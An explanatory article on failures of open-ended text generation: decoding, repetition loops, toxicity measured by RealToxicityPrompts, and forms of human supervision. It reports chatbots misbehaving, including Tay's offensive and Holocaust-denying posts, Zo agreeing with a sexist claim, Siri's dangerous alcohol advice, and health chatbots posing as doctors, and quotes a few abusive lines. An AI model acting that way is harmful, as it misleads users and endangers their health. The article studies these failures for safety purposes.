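# Failures of open-ended text generation and the debate over human supervision

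## How a model writes open-ended text, and what can go wrong

Open-ended text generation is writing by a computer program, such as conversation or stories, that has many acceptable continuations and no fixed list of answers. Today this is done by language models, which are neural networks that assign a probability to every possible next piece of text and write by choosing one piece after another. Such a model can talk about almost anything, but it can also get stuck on a phrase, lose track of the subject, insult the user or agree with a plan that will hurt someone, and its developers often cannot predict when it will. Some researchers therefore want a person to approve the output, or at least monitor it. Others reply that people are bad at this kind of monitoring, or that it costs too much.

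### From scores to sentences

Engineers call the pieces of text tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the network processes all the text so far, including the user's message, any instructions from the operator and the part of the reply that already exists. It then computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

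p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a number the developer or operator sets. A separate routine, the decoder, uses these probabilities to pick one token and adds it to the text. The computation then runs again for the next token.

The decoder can take the most likely token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. It can also sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 20% comes up about one time in five. When the decoder samples, a low temperature makes the choice more predictable by concentrating probability on the top-scoring tokens, while a high temperature makes it more random by spreading the probability out.

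In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy example in which a customer-support program receives the words "refund order please" and must choose among four next tokens, each standing for an action.

| Next token | Raw score | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 25.5% |
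| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 7.9% |

The scores are identical in both columns, but the program denies the refund in roughly one run out of a thousand at the lower temperature and about one in thirteen at the higher one. Every later token builds on the choice, so a reply that opens with a refusal will probably go on to justify it.

In long texts, greedy decoding tends to produce repetition, and unrestricted sampling eventually picks an odd token. Developers therefore use compromises such as nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens.

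### Free text and menus

*The Curious Case of Neural Text DeGeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes open-ended generation, where the context rules some things out but leaves the model a lot of freedom, from directed generation, such as translation or summarising, where the input tightly limits what a good output can be. The line between them is blurry, and a conversation with a definite goal, like booking a table, falls somewhere in between.

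An operator can also limit a model to a fixed list of replies, as Google did with Smart Reply, an email feature that offered users three short answers to tap. The model described in *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) could produce a response to any message, but the team did not trust it to do so in public. It had learned from real email, where people write "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone". Blocking bad words would not have solved this, since people can be offensive without them. The team therefore collected the most frequent sentences from anonymised email, grouped them by intent ("thanks", "sorry", "cannot make it") and had human raters check that the replies belonged in their groups. The model then only ranked the replies on this list, which was still long enough for the system to produce about 12,900 different suggestions a day.

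In *Lighthouse*, an account of a chatbot for civil rights archives, Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026) call a system "answer-closed" if people have written, vetted or configured everything it can return before it goes live, which makes it possible to check every answer. In *Reaching the last mile?*, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) likewise note that developers can review and clinically validate every reply of a rule-based medical chatbot in advance, while the replies of a generative one do not exist until a patient asks. However, an answer-closed system has no good answer to a question nobody anticipated.

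No one can read every text a model could write. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of just 20 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence. Nearly all are gibberish with a negligible probability, but some of the rare ones are harmful, and testers who sample a model's replies will mostly miss them. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who runs it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a million users who send the same prompt will get around a hundred dangerous answers.

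*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that partly solves this problem. It takes one prompt and explores the possible replies, always extending the most likely unfinished one. An automatic checker marks each complete reply as acceptable or not. The total probability of the accepted replies is a guaranteed minimum for how often the model behaves acceptably on that prompt, and one minus the total for the rejected replies is a guaranteed maximum. The gap between the two is the probability of the replies left unexplored. On five models with downloadable weights, the method certified as risky up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling-based verifier did with the same budget. But each guarantee covers only one prompt and whatever the checker counts as harm. Although the team can extend the results statistically to a defined population of prompts, nobody can list everything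 that users will type.

Restricting a model to a menu of approved replies does not guarantee good behaviour either. Reviewers who approve the sentence "Sure, I'll be there" cannot check in advance every message it might answer, and some of the failures below come from how a reply was paired with a message.

### Kinds of failure

The crudest failure is degenerate text, which is repetitive or incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues observed both problems in GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019. The model repeated itself when the decoder searched for the most probable text and became incoherent when the decoder sampled from the full vocabulary. Off-topic output can be fluent but has nothing to do with what the user asked. Toxic output is rude, hateful or abusive, and how bad it is depends partly on the audience. For example, a chatbot named Alana once read out part of a news article and announced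 that "Santa Claus is definitely dead", which would be a problem only if children were listening. Harmful agreement is the dangerous form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. The last kind of failure is false or unqualified advice, where the model gets a serious matter wrong or takes on a job that calls for a doctor or a lawyer.

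Loops and digressions mostly waste the reader's time, but abuse, agreement and bad advice can hurt someone. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) names each of these three failures.

The Instigator effect occurs when the system itself starts the harm. One example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in March 2016 and then shut down because it produced offensive language, including a message that feminists should "burn in hell".

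In the Yea-sayer effect, a user says something harmful and the system agrees. When researchers told Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, it answered "Heck women :(".

The Impostor effect occurs when people trust a system in a role it cannot fill. A participant in a study of voice assistants told Apple's Siri about taking OxyContin, a strong opioid, and asked how many drinks would be safe that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. The participant took this to mean that drinking was fine until ten, a mistake the researchers judged could have been fatal.

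In 2021 the term "Impostor effect" covered only unsafe advice in critical situations. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022) widened it in *SAFETYKIT* to any false impression of what the system is or can do, such as letting users believe they are talking to a human. The wider definition still fits more recent systems. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a survey of 1,055 customised health chatbots, current to September 2024, in which 59% presented themselves as medical experts, with words like "Doctor" or "Therapist" in the name or description. No European, American or Australian authority had approved any of them as a medical device.

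Any text generator can produce the Instigator effect, but the Yea-sayer and Impostor effects occur only in conversation, because the harm in a reply can depend on the message it answers. "I agree with you!" is harmless on its own but vile as a reply to a hateful message. The remedies therefore differ. Dinan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained on filtered data produced less offensive text of its own but still responded inappropriately to abuse. They argue that cleaner data may fix much of the Instigator effect, but that the other two require a system that can recognise a dangerous situation. Kuki, an older type of chatbot that runs largely on hand-written rules, also gave some unsafe replies when the group tested it.

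### What "unpredictable" means

People who call language models unpredictable may mean any of several problems, and fixing one often does not help with the others.

One complaint about language models is that the same prompt can give different answers. The obvious cause is sampling, but its randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, so an engineer who fixes the generator's starting point and everything else about the computation gets the same text again. In practice, the rest of the computation is hard to hold constant. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that commercial services give varying answers even at temperature 0, where the decoder should always take the top token. One cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order of the arithmetic and thus the rounding. According to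 a blog post about that work, *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, the company sent one large model 1,000 identical requests and got 80 different outputs, which matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are affected more. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a tiny rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of steps and change the accuracy of the result.

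Another complaint is that a trivial change in the prompt can change the answer, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. In the tests reported in *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and odd spacing lowered the accuracy of even the largest models by several points, and commercial frontier models were similarly susceptible. Those tests have right answers, so they provide little direct evidence about stories or conversation. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) reports that newer models need less careful wording but still react to phrasing, the order of turns and the requested format.

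A model can also behave in ways its developer did not foresee. Holtzman (2023), in his doctoral dissertation *Interpretation Errors*, argues that this happens because nobody designed the models for a specific purpose, so researchers have to discover their quirks afterwards, as they would with a natural system. Such a failure can be entirely deterministic. If a model gives the same terrible advice every time someone asks a certain question, and no tester ever asked it, lowering the temperature will not help. This kind of failure matters most for supervision because a person may recognise a new failure on sight, whereas a developer can write rules only against failures that somebody has thought of.

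### Three forms of human supervision

Human supervision is any arrangement in which a person can stop or correct a model's output. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) sort these arrangements by what would happen if the person did nothing. Their distinction gives three forms of supervision.

Review before sending means that a person approves or edits each output before anyone else receives it. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate, since nothing goes out unless the reviewer acts. It is the only form of supervision that can reliably keep the first harmful message from arriving, but it stops only what the reviewer notices. A reviewer can spot a loop or a slur at a glance but may miss a wrong dose in a well-written paragraph. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, makes this worse. *Data Governance for Generative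 and Agentic AI*, a 2026 overview, calls approval of each decision the strongest and slowest form of control, and adds that it degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

With live monitoring, messages go out without approval while a person follows the conversation and can step in. The person is now a switch, in Baum and Laux's terms, and the conversation continues unless they act. This works better for harm that builds up over many messages, such as when a chatbot agrees with the user a little more each time, than for a single disastrous reply, which the user may read before the supervisor does. It also depends on the supervisor's attention, which fades over time.

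In review after the fact, a person reads some conversations after the messages have been sent, usually those that a program has flagged. The reviewer can have the system adjusted or retrained to protect later users, but this does not help the user who already received bad advice unless somebody follows up. A conversation that the program fails to flag may never be reviewed. If an operator holds back a day's messages until someone has read them, that is still review before sending, despite the delay, because the reviewer can act before anyone receives them.

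A person in the right position to oversee an AI system may still be unable to do so. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that an overseer needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to change it. Without these, they warn, an organisation gets an illusion of control, in which someone is responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that providers of general-purpose chatbots leave much of the checking to users, disclosing that the system can make mistakes and recommending that users verify what matters. That advice is reasonable for someone looking at a garbled paragraph, but much less useful to someone who asked a medical question because they did not know the answer.

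## Repetition and incoherence: from GPT-2 to reasoning models

Researchers have studied degenerate text for years and know a fair amount about what causes it. In 2019, Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of an invented news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and used different decoders to continue the same prompt. With one decoder, the model credited the unicorn study to the National Autonomous University of Mexico and then wrote the university's name over and over. With another, it described "Bolivian Cavalleros" that "speak huge, beautiful, paradisiacal Bolivian linguistic thing".

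### Why the likeliest text loops

The first decoder used beam search, which tracks several unfinished texts at once (here 32) and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 assigns a much lower average probability per token to human writing than to the looping text, so a more thorough search would not have helped. People repeatedly use words that are hard to predict, and the group conjectured that this may be because they avoid stating the obvious.

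This explains bland text, but loops have a further cause. Each time a phrase appeared, GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to it appearing again. This held for the vast majority of phrases the group tried, even randomly chosen ones. After a few copies, another copy becomes the most likely continuation, so a decoder that always picks the most likely one keeps repeating the phrase.

### Why unrestricted sampling rambles

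The second decoder sampled from the full vocabulary. GPT-2 gives most tokens a tiny probability, but there are tens of thousands of them, and together they come up more often than they should. Holtzman and colleagues call them the "unreliable tail". Once the decoder draws an odd token, the model has to continue from it, which makes another odd token more likely.

Nucleus sampling, their remedy, cuts off the tail of unlikely tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The cat fell asleep on the" and the developer has set a threshold p of 0.95. The decoder sorts the possible next tokens by probability and adds up their probabilities from the top until the total is at least 0.95. It discards the remaining tokens, divides each kept token's probability by the total (here 0.96), and samples the next token from the resulting distribution.

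| Next token | Original probability | Running total | Probability after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 50% | 50% | 52.1% |
| sofa | 25% | 75% | 26.0% |
| floor | 15% | 90% | 15.6% |
| roof | 6% | 96% | 6.3% |
| thousands of others, together | 4% | 100% | 0% |

If the tail held 4% of the probability at every step, a passage of 200 tokens would contain about eight tail tokens. The number of tokens kept after cutting the tail changes from step to step. After "the United States of", the token "America" might hold 97% of the probability, and the decoder would keep only that token. An older method, top-k sampling, always keeps the same number of tokens, which is too many in a case like this and too few where hundreds of words would fit.

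To compare the methods, the group had GPT-2 continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability.

| Source of the text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |
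| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search (16 texts in play) | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling from the full vocabulary | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Nucleus sampling came close to human text on both counts. It also had the best score on a measure that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities, at 0.97 against 0.67 for sampling from the full vocabulary. Its output still had problems, such as a story about stranded whales that turned into one about birds. The method began as a rule of thumb, but Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave a theoretical reason why discarding unlikely tokens works. They proved that dropping every token below some probability can guarantee that every token drawn could really occur at that point in the text.

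In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Welleck and colleagues proposed changing the model instead of the decoder. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next token. Unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of tokens that already appear in the text, unless one of them is the correct next token. In the formula from *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021), each such token with probability q adds a penalty of −log(1 − q), which is about 0.01 when q is 1% and 2.3 when q is 90%.

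### Loops in reasoning models

Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine of these models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, and counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

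At temperature 0, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, compared with 37% for a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Developers often train a small "student" model on text written by a larger "teacher" model, and a student that had learned perfectly would loop no more than its teacher. But OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in only 4%. The student also looped far more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%). Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a key cause of looping.

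They give a small proof of how this could happen. Suppose that in a certain kind of situation the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and repeats something it has already established with probability p = 0.3. The situation comes in n = 5 equally common variants, each with a different correct step. Repeating oneself is easy to learn, because it looks the same in all five. Now suppose the student cannot tell the variants apart. Training rewards it for matching the overall frequencies, so it gives 0.3 to repetition and spreads the remaining 0.7 evenly over the five candidate steps:

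(1 − p) / n = 0.7 / 5 = 0.14

Greedy decoding would take the correct step every time with the teacher's probabilities, but with the student's it repeats, because repeating has a probability of 0.3 and the correct step only 0.14. This returns the student to where it was, so it makes the same choice again. With these numbers, three indistinguishable variants are enough to cause a loop, because each gets 0.7 / 3, or about 0.23, which is less than 0.3.

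One of the student's real failures resembles complete confusion, though that is an extreme assumption. In a problem about pairing letters into words, the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, kept restating that each word has its letters in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text off just before the final loop and had both models continue it. All five of the student's greedy continuations got stuck, and none of the teacher's did. Among 50 continuations sampled at temperature 0.7, one of the student's contained a useful insight, compared with 34 of the teacher's.

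Pipis and colleagues found another cause of looping by training a small model to find paths through a graph in which five branches were equally good to try. The model learned nearly equal probabilities for the branches, but it tended to slightly favour the same ones each time it returned to the junction. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, so the model tended to repeat the same choice, and it solved only 44% of the puzzles. With some randomness in decoding, it solved about 99%.

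### Why loops last

A model's output becomes part of its input, and in training data, text that has already repeated a line many times is likely to repeat it again. To test whether this could sustain a loop, Pipis and colleagues trained a graph model on data in which one example in a thousand was a pure loop. This hardly affected how the model began an answer, but once it had started looping, the probability of another repetition climbed towards 1.

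In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) measured this build-up in eleven open models by repeating passages up to 200 times and computing the probability of another copy. The chance that a loop continues is the product of these probabilities. If each copy has a 99% chance of following the last, about 37% of loops continue for another hundred copies, but at 99.99% about 99% of them do.

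Chen and Wang also found that nucleus sampling can make a loop impossible to escape. At p = 0.9, once the next token of the loop has a probability of 90% or more, it fills the nucleus by itself and the decoder discards every alternative. By the end of their test, this had happened at every position in 71% to 100% of the repeated passages, depending on the model. Sampling from the full vocabulary always leaves some chance of escape, although it may be too small to matter. The models' growing confidence was evidently a bigger problem than truncation. When Chen and Wang turned truncation off but kept a temperature of 0.6, two models still looped until the length limit in 53 and 40 of 360 generations, compared with 59 and 54 at the developers' recommended settings.

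A higher temperature makes it easier for a model to leave a loop, and most providers of reasoning models recommend one for this reason. Pipis and colleagues call it a stopgap because it does not correct the model's mistaken probabilities. In a graph puzzle where the correct step was hard to learn, their model at temperature 1 escaped its loops but still had not learned the correct path, and its answers were 2.74 times as long as a perfect learner's. In the version with five equally good branches, the errors were small, and a higher temperature shortened answers to nearly the ideal length.

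Developers can also penalise tokens that the text has already used, but good writing needs to reuse some tokens. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) set a strong penalty on a model from Google's Gemma 4 family and asked it for a computer program. In 22 of 30 attempts, the code degenerated until it hit the length limit. Because the model had already used the command "writeln!", which was then penalised, it wrote the made-up command "writable!" instead. The same setting turned a stock refusal into "I cannot help with thus".

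A more selective method, DRY, which Weidmann and colleagues evaluate in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), penalises a token only if it would extend a sequence that has already occurred. Chen and Wang found that DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations constantly reuse expressions. It also missed loops made of short lines, since it stops matching at line breaks and colons. They added a penalty that grows with the number of copies. In 1,800 attempts at lists, tables and similar output, this cut the loops that ran to the length limit from 150 to 0. But when a user asked for a text to be repeated word for word, the success rate fell from above 90% to about 10%, with or without the added penalty.

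### How often it happens

The largest count comes from Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*. They gave 16 open models a short, neutral opening such as "Actually," and let them write up to 4,096 tokens, collecting 256,000 samples in total. They called a sample degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters appeared five or more times in a row and the repetition made up at least 5% of the output. Overall, 6.8% of samples were degenerate, ranging from 1.9% for the DeepSeek family to 10.3% for Qwen. In over 96% of these cases, the repetition continued until the length limit.

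Kwon and Zou used nucleus sampling, the 2019 remedy, at temperature 1, and it did not prevent these loops. Output length may explain part of the difference from the 0.36% that Holtzman and colleagues measured. Even in the DeepSeek family, where degeneration started earliest, it began on average about 3,000 characters in, well past the end of a 200-token passage.

These figures are a poor guide to how often a chatbot user will see a loop, because Kwon and Zou removed the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. With the template in place, the models often replied to such an opening with a short question about what the user wanted. The repeated phrases were sometimes left over from chat training, like "let me know". One Llama sample contained working links to someone's personal Facebook and Instagram accounts.

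With normal formatting, how often a model loops depends heavily on the task. In Chen and Wang's tests at recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 0% of responses to requests for prose and 21% of responses to requests for structured output such as tables and logs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 7% and 16%. Lazaridis and colleagues found that all four Gemma 4 models they tested had difficulty with long factual lists. The smallest looped in seven of eight attempts to list the 88 constellations. In one of those seven, the first 47 entries were mostly right and every entry from 48 to 88 was "Volans".

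Commercial models also loop, though less often. For *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025 and since superseded, looped on about 5% to 7% of them, while one open model with 7 billion parameters looped on 62%. Neither commercial model looped on AIME problems or on a general test of graduate-level knowledge.

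Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But their results vary by model family. In their tests, the looping rate fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion in the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which Pipis and colleagues also tested. It stayed near 30% at every size in the newer Qwen3 family. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports fewer loops from larger models in failed attempts at AIME problems, which is consistent with Pipis and colleagues. Larger size probably reduces looping within some families, but it does not do so on every kind of problem.

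### Training data or the trained network

Researchers disagree about whether loops come from the training data or from the trained network. Li and colleagues argued for the data in *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023). They trained copies of GPT-2 on texts sorted by how repetitive they were, and the models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition. They also partly blocked the network's attention to repeated words during training, and took the result as evidence that the link is causal.

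The argument that the network itself causes repetition starts from copying circuits, which find earlier occurrences of the current words and promote whatever came next. In September 2026, *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* reported that runaway repetition already leaves traces in a network's early layers, and that suppressing them there substantially reduces the repetition. Lazaridis and colleagues permanently altered a few components in each Gemma 4 model. On held-out prompts and random seeds, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 generations. This does not show that they found the cause, because the components that seemed responsible varied from one loop to the next, and in one of the four models the chosen edit did no better than random edits of the same size.

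Also in September, Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared two model families trained on the same public dataset, The Pile. The test gives a model two random tokens, then repeatedly adds the most likely next token, using only the latest two tokens as input. Vera Zúñiga ran it from 96 starting points and counted how often the model ended up repeating a single token forever. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters did so from 43% of the starting points, compared with 5% for a GPT-Neo model with 125 million, and the contrast held for larger versions. Most models in both families tended to reach the same token, a line break, but only Pythia kept repeating it.

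The same data can thus produce different behaviour, at least on this test. But Vera Zúñiga stresses that an observation cannot refute Li and colleagues' training experiments, and that the test is far from normal use, since adding nine tokens of context can change the result.

Neither account is complete. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from a teacher that rarely loops, so repetition in its training text probably doesn't fully explain its own loops. Chen and Wang's October 2026 results add the decoder as a factor, since the same network can stay stuck in a loop under one sampling rule and escape under another. The software that runs the model can also matter. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that one Llama model looped in 13% of episodes in one implementation and in under 1% in another, with identical weights. Most plausibly, training data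 teaches a network to copy, gaps in what it has learned lead it into a loop, and the decoder determines whether it gets out.

### What software can catch

A program can find verbatim loops without a human reader if someone chooses the rule carefully. When Pipis and colleagues relaxed their rule to count any sequence of 10 tokens that appears 10 times, QwQ-32B's measured looping rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged, and nearly all were false alarms, such as a formula repeated for good reason. Lazaridis and colleagues checked their own detector against human judgements of 81 outputs. About 88% of the outputs it flagged were real loops, and it found about 82% of all the real loops.

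Software can also stop a loop during generation. Once a response passes 4,000 tokens, the detector in *EMO* (2026) ends it if the share of new tokens drops below a tenth of its earlier level. On the examples used to calibrate it, the detector caught 97% of degenerate responses and interrupted no normal ones.

Predicting a loop before it starts is harder. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites detectors that predicted 64% to 76% of loops more than a thousand tokens ahead, but also flagged 24% to 34% of normal responses. Those tests used equal numbers of looping and normal responses. If only 50 responses in 1,000 were going to loop, a detector that caught 70% of loops and flagged 30% of normal responses would catch 35 loops and interrupt 285 normal responses.

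Counting repeated words does not detect a model that keeps going over the same ideas in different words. *Right On Q* (2026) excludes this behavior from its definition of looping, "however unproductive" it may be. Duan and colleagues found that it tends to precede verbatim repetition and is visible in the network's internal activity, which developers can monitor but outside users cannot. Verbatim repetition does not always follow. When Lazaridis and colleagues gave their larger edited models more room to write, many of the remaining failures were endless self-correction. One model wrote thousands of tokens about the title of a single television episode, including "I am looping".

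Incoherence is even harder for software to judge. High perplexity can reveal gibberish, but Holtzman and colleagues concluded that statistics cannot properly measure whether a text makes sense, and had 20 people rate each of 200 passages per decoding method. An answer can also be bad without looping, so counting repetitions alone can show an improvement when answers have become worse. After Lazaridis and colleagues edited the smallest Gemma model, it looped less on the held-back prompts, but its lists covered 70% of the correct items, down from 80%.

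## Toxic text from harmless prompts: the RealToxicityPrompts experiment

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, with the persona of a 19-year-old American woman. The company took it down about 16 hours later, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist or sexist. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up". Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Microsoft's head of research apologised on 25 March.

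Users had provoked much of this. Many of the worst tweets came from people who told Tay to "repeat after me", and a Microsoft spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". But the Holocaust answer did not come from that trick, and eWeek reported that Tay had moved on from parroting people to producing offensive messages of its own. (A week later Microsoft put Tay back online by accident, and it got stuck in a loop, tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second.)

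Tay learned from the people who talked to it, so the incident did not show what a model would do unprovoked. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested this on a large scale in *RealToxicityPrompts*, where they measured the Instigator effect introduced earlier.

### Twenty-five continuations per prompt

The researchers started with OpenWebText, a public collection of about eight million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. They gave each sentence a toxicity score, picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, and cut all 100,000 in half. The first half of each sentence, usually about a dozen tokens, became the prompt.

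The scores came from Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely readers are to find a comment so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that they leave the discussion. Gehman and colleagues called a text toxic if it scored at least 0.5. By that standard, about 22,000 of the prompts were toxic and 77,000 were not.

Five models then wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens long, using nucleus sampling. They were GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, and CTRL in two modes, one for general web text and one for Wikipedia-style text. All were raw models, which continue a text and have no training as assistants. The researchers tested GPT-3 without OpenAI's content filter, according to the Allen Institute for AI's web page about the study, *Real Toxicity Prompts*.

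RealToxicityPrompts reports two measures. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. If the highest scores for three prompts were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the expected maximum toxicity would be 0.5 and the toxicity probability one third.

| Model | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
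|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL | 0.52 | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia mode | 0.49 | 44% | 82% |

Model size made little difference. GPT-3 had about 1,400 times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 in the test, but its results were nearly the same.

### From one reply to twenty-five

It would be easy to conclude from the table that GPT-2 answered every second harmless prompt with abuse. But a prompt counts as a failure here if even one continuation in 25 is toxic. Suppose each continuation has a probability p of being toxic, independently of the others. The chance that one continuation is clean is 1 − p, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one toxic continuation is:

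1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 2% and n = 25, this is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%. With 100 continuations, it is about 87%. A model that writes clean text 98% of the time can therefore still score badly on this measure. Whether 2% is tolerable depends on the use, but *GLaM* (2021), a paper about a large Google model, describes even one toxic suggestion in 100 as "likely to be very problematic for applications".

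Some prompts are much riskier than others, so GPT-2's 48% can't be converted directly into a rate for single replies. If every prompt were equally risky, 48% would correspond to about a 2.6% chance that any one continuation is toxic. If instead one prompt in ten had a 20% chance of a toxic continuation and the rest had none, the average would be 2%, but only about 10% of the prompts would produce anything toxic in 25 tries. A developer who wants to know how often users will see toxic text should therefore measure single replies as well.

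### How harmless the prompts were

The experiment classed a prompt as non-toxic based on the prompt's own score, without the rest of the sentence, and some of these prompts plainly invite an insult. One ends with "someone being an", another with "called me". The sampling made such prompts common. Half of the 100,000 full sentences scored 0.5 or more, but only 22,000 of the prompts did, so more than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts began toxic sentences. *GLaM* likewise attributes the fairly high toxicity of the human-written continuations to how the prompts were selected.

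The experiment thus probably overstates how often ordinary text would lead a raw model to write something toxic. But it does show that a model can produce toxic text without a slur in the prompt to copy, or without any prompt at all. When Gehman and colleagues had GPT-2 write without a prompt, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 was 33%. For all five models, the expected maximum toxicity score passed 0.5 within 100 unprompted texts.

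### Toxicity in the training data

A raw model learns to predict its training text, so the group scored that text too. In OpenWebText, 2.1% of the documents were toxic. In WebText, the private collection on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, the figure was 4.3%, or roughly 340,000 documents, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities. At least 40,000 WebText documents had appeared on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which it had banned. GPT-1, the most toxic model, was trained on books, and 9.1% of a sample of 100,000 sentences from them were toxic.

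Five models are too few to establish a cause, but a further experiment also suggests that toxic training data makes a model's output more toxic. The researchers continued GPT-2's training on about 150,000 of the most toxic documents in OpenWebText, and the toxicity probability for non-toxic prompts rose from 48% to 77%. Training on the same number of the least toxic documents instead lowered it to 23%. The prompt also affected CTRL in Wikipedia mode, whose text was much less toxic than the other models' without a prompt but almost as toxic with one.

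### Remedies

The extra training on clean documents was one of five remedies that Gehman and colleagues tried on GPT-2.

| Remedy | How it works | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48% | 88% |
| Labels | Training texts carry a "toxic" or "non-toxic" label, and the prompt then carries the second | 44% | 84% |
| Word filter | The decoder never completes a word on a list of slurs and swearwords | 43% | 81% |
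| Vocabulary shift | The decoder raises the scores of tokens typical of non-toxic text | 39% | 80% |
| Further training | The model trains on clean documents | 23% | 59% |
| PPLM | A classifier adjusts the network's internal activity while it writes | 17% (10 tries) | 49% (10 tries) |

The word filter helped little, since text can be offensive without bad words. PPLM looks best, but it took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, so the researchers ran it on fewer prompts and sampled only 10 continuations of each instead of 25. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in those 10 was 17%. It would rise to 37% in 25 tries if all prompts were equally risky, but would stay close to 17% if a few prompts accounted for all the risk. PPLM may therefore have been no better than further training.

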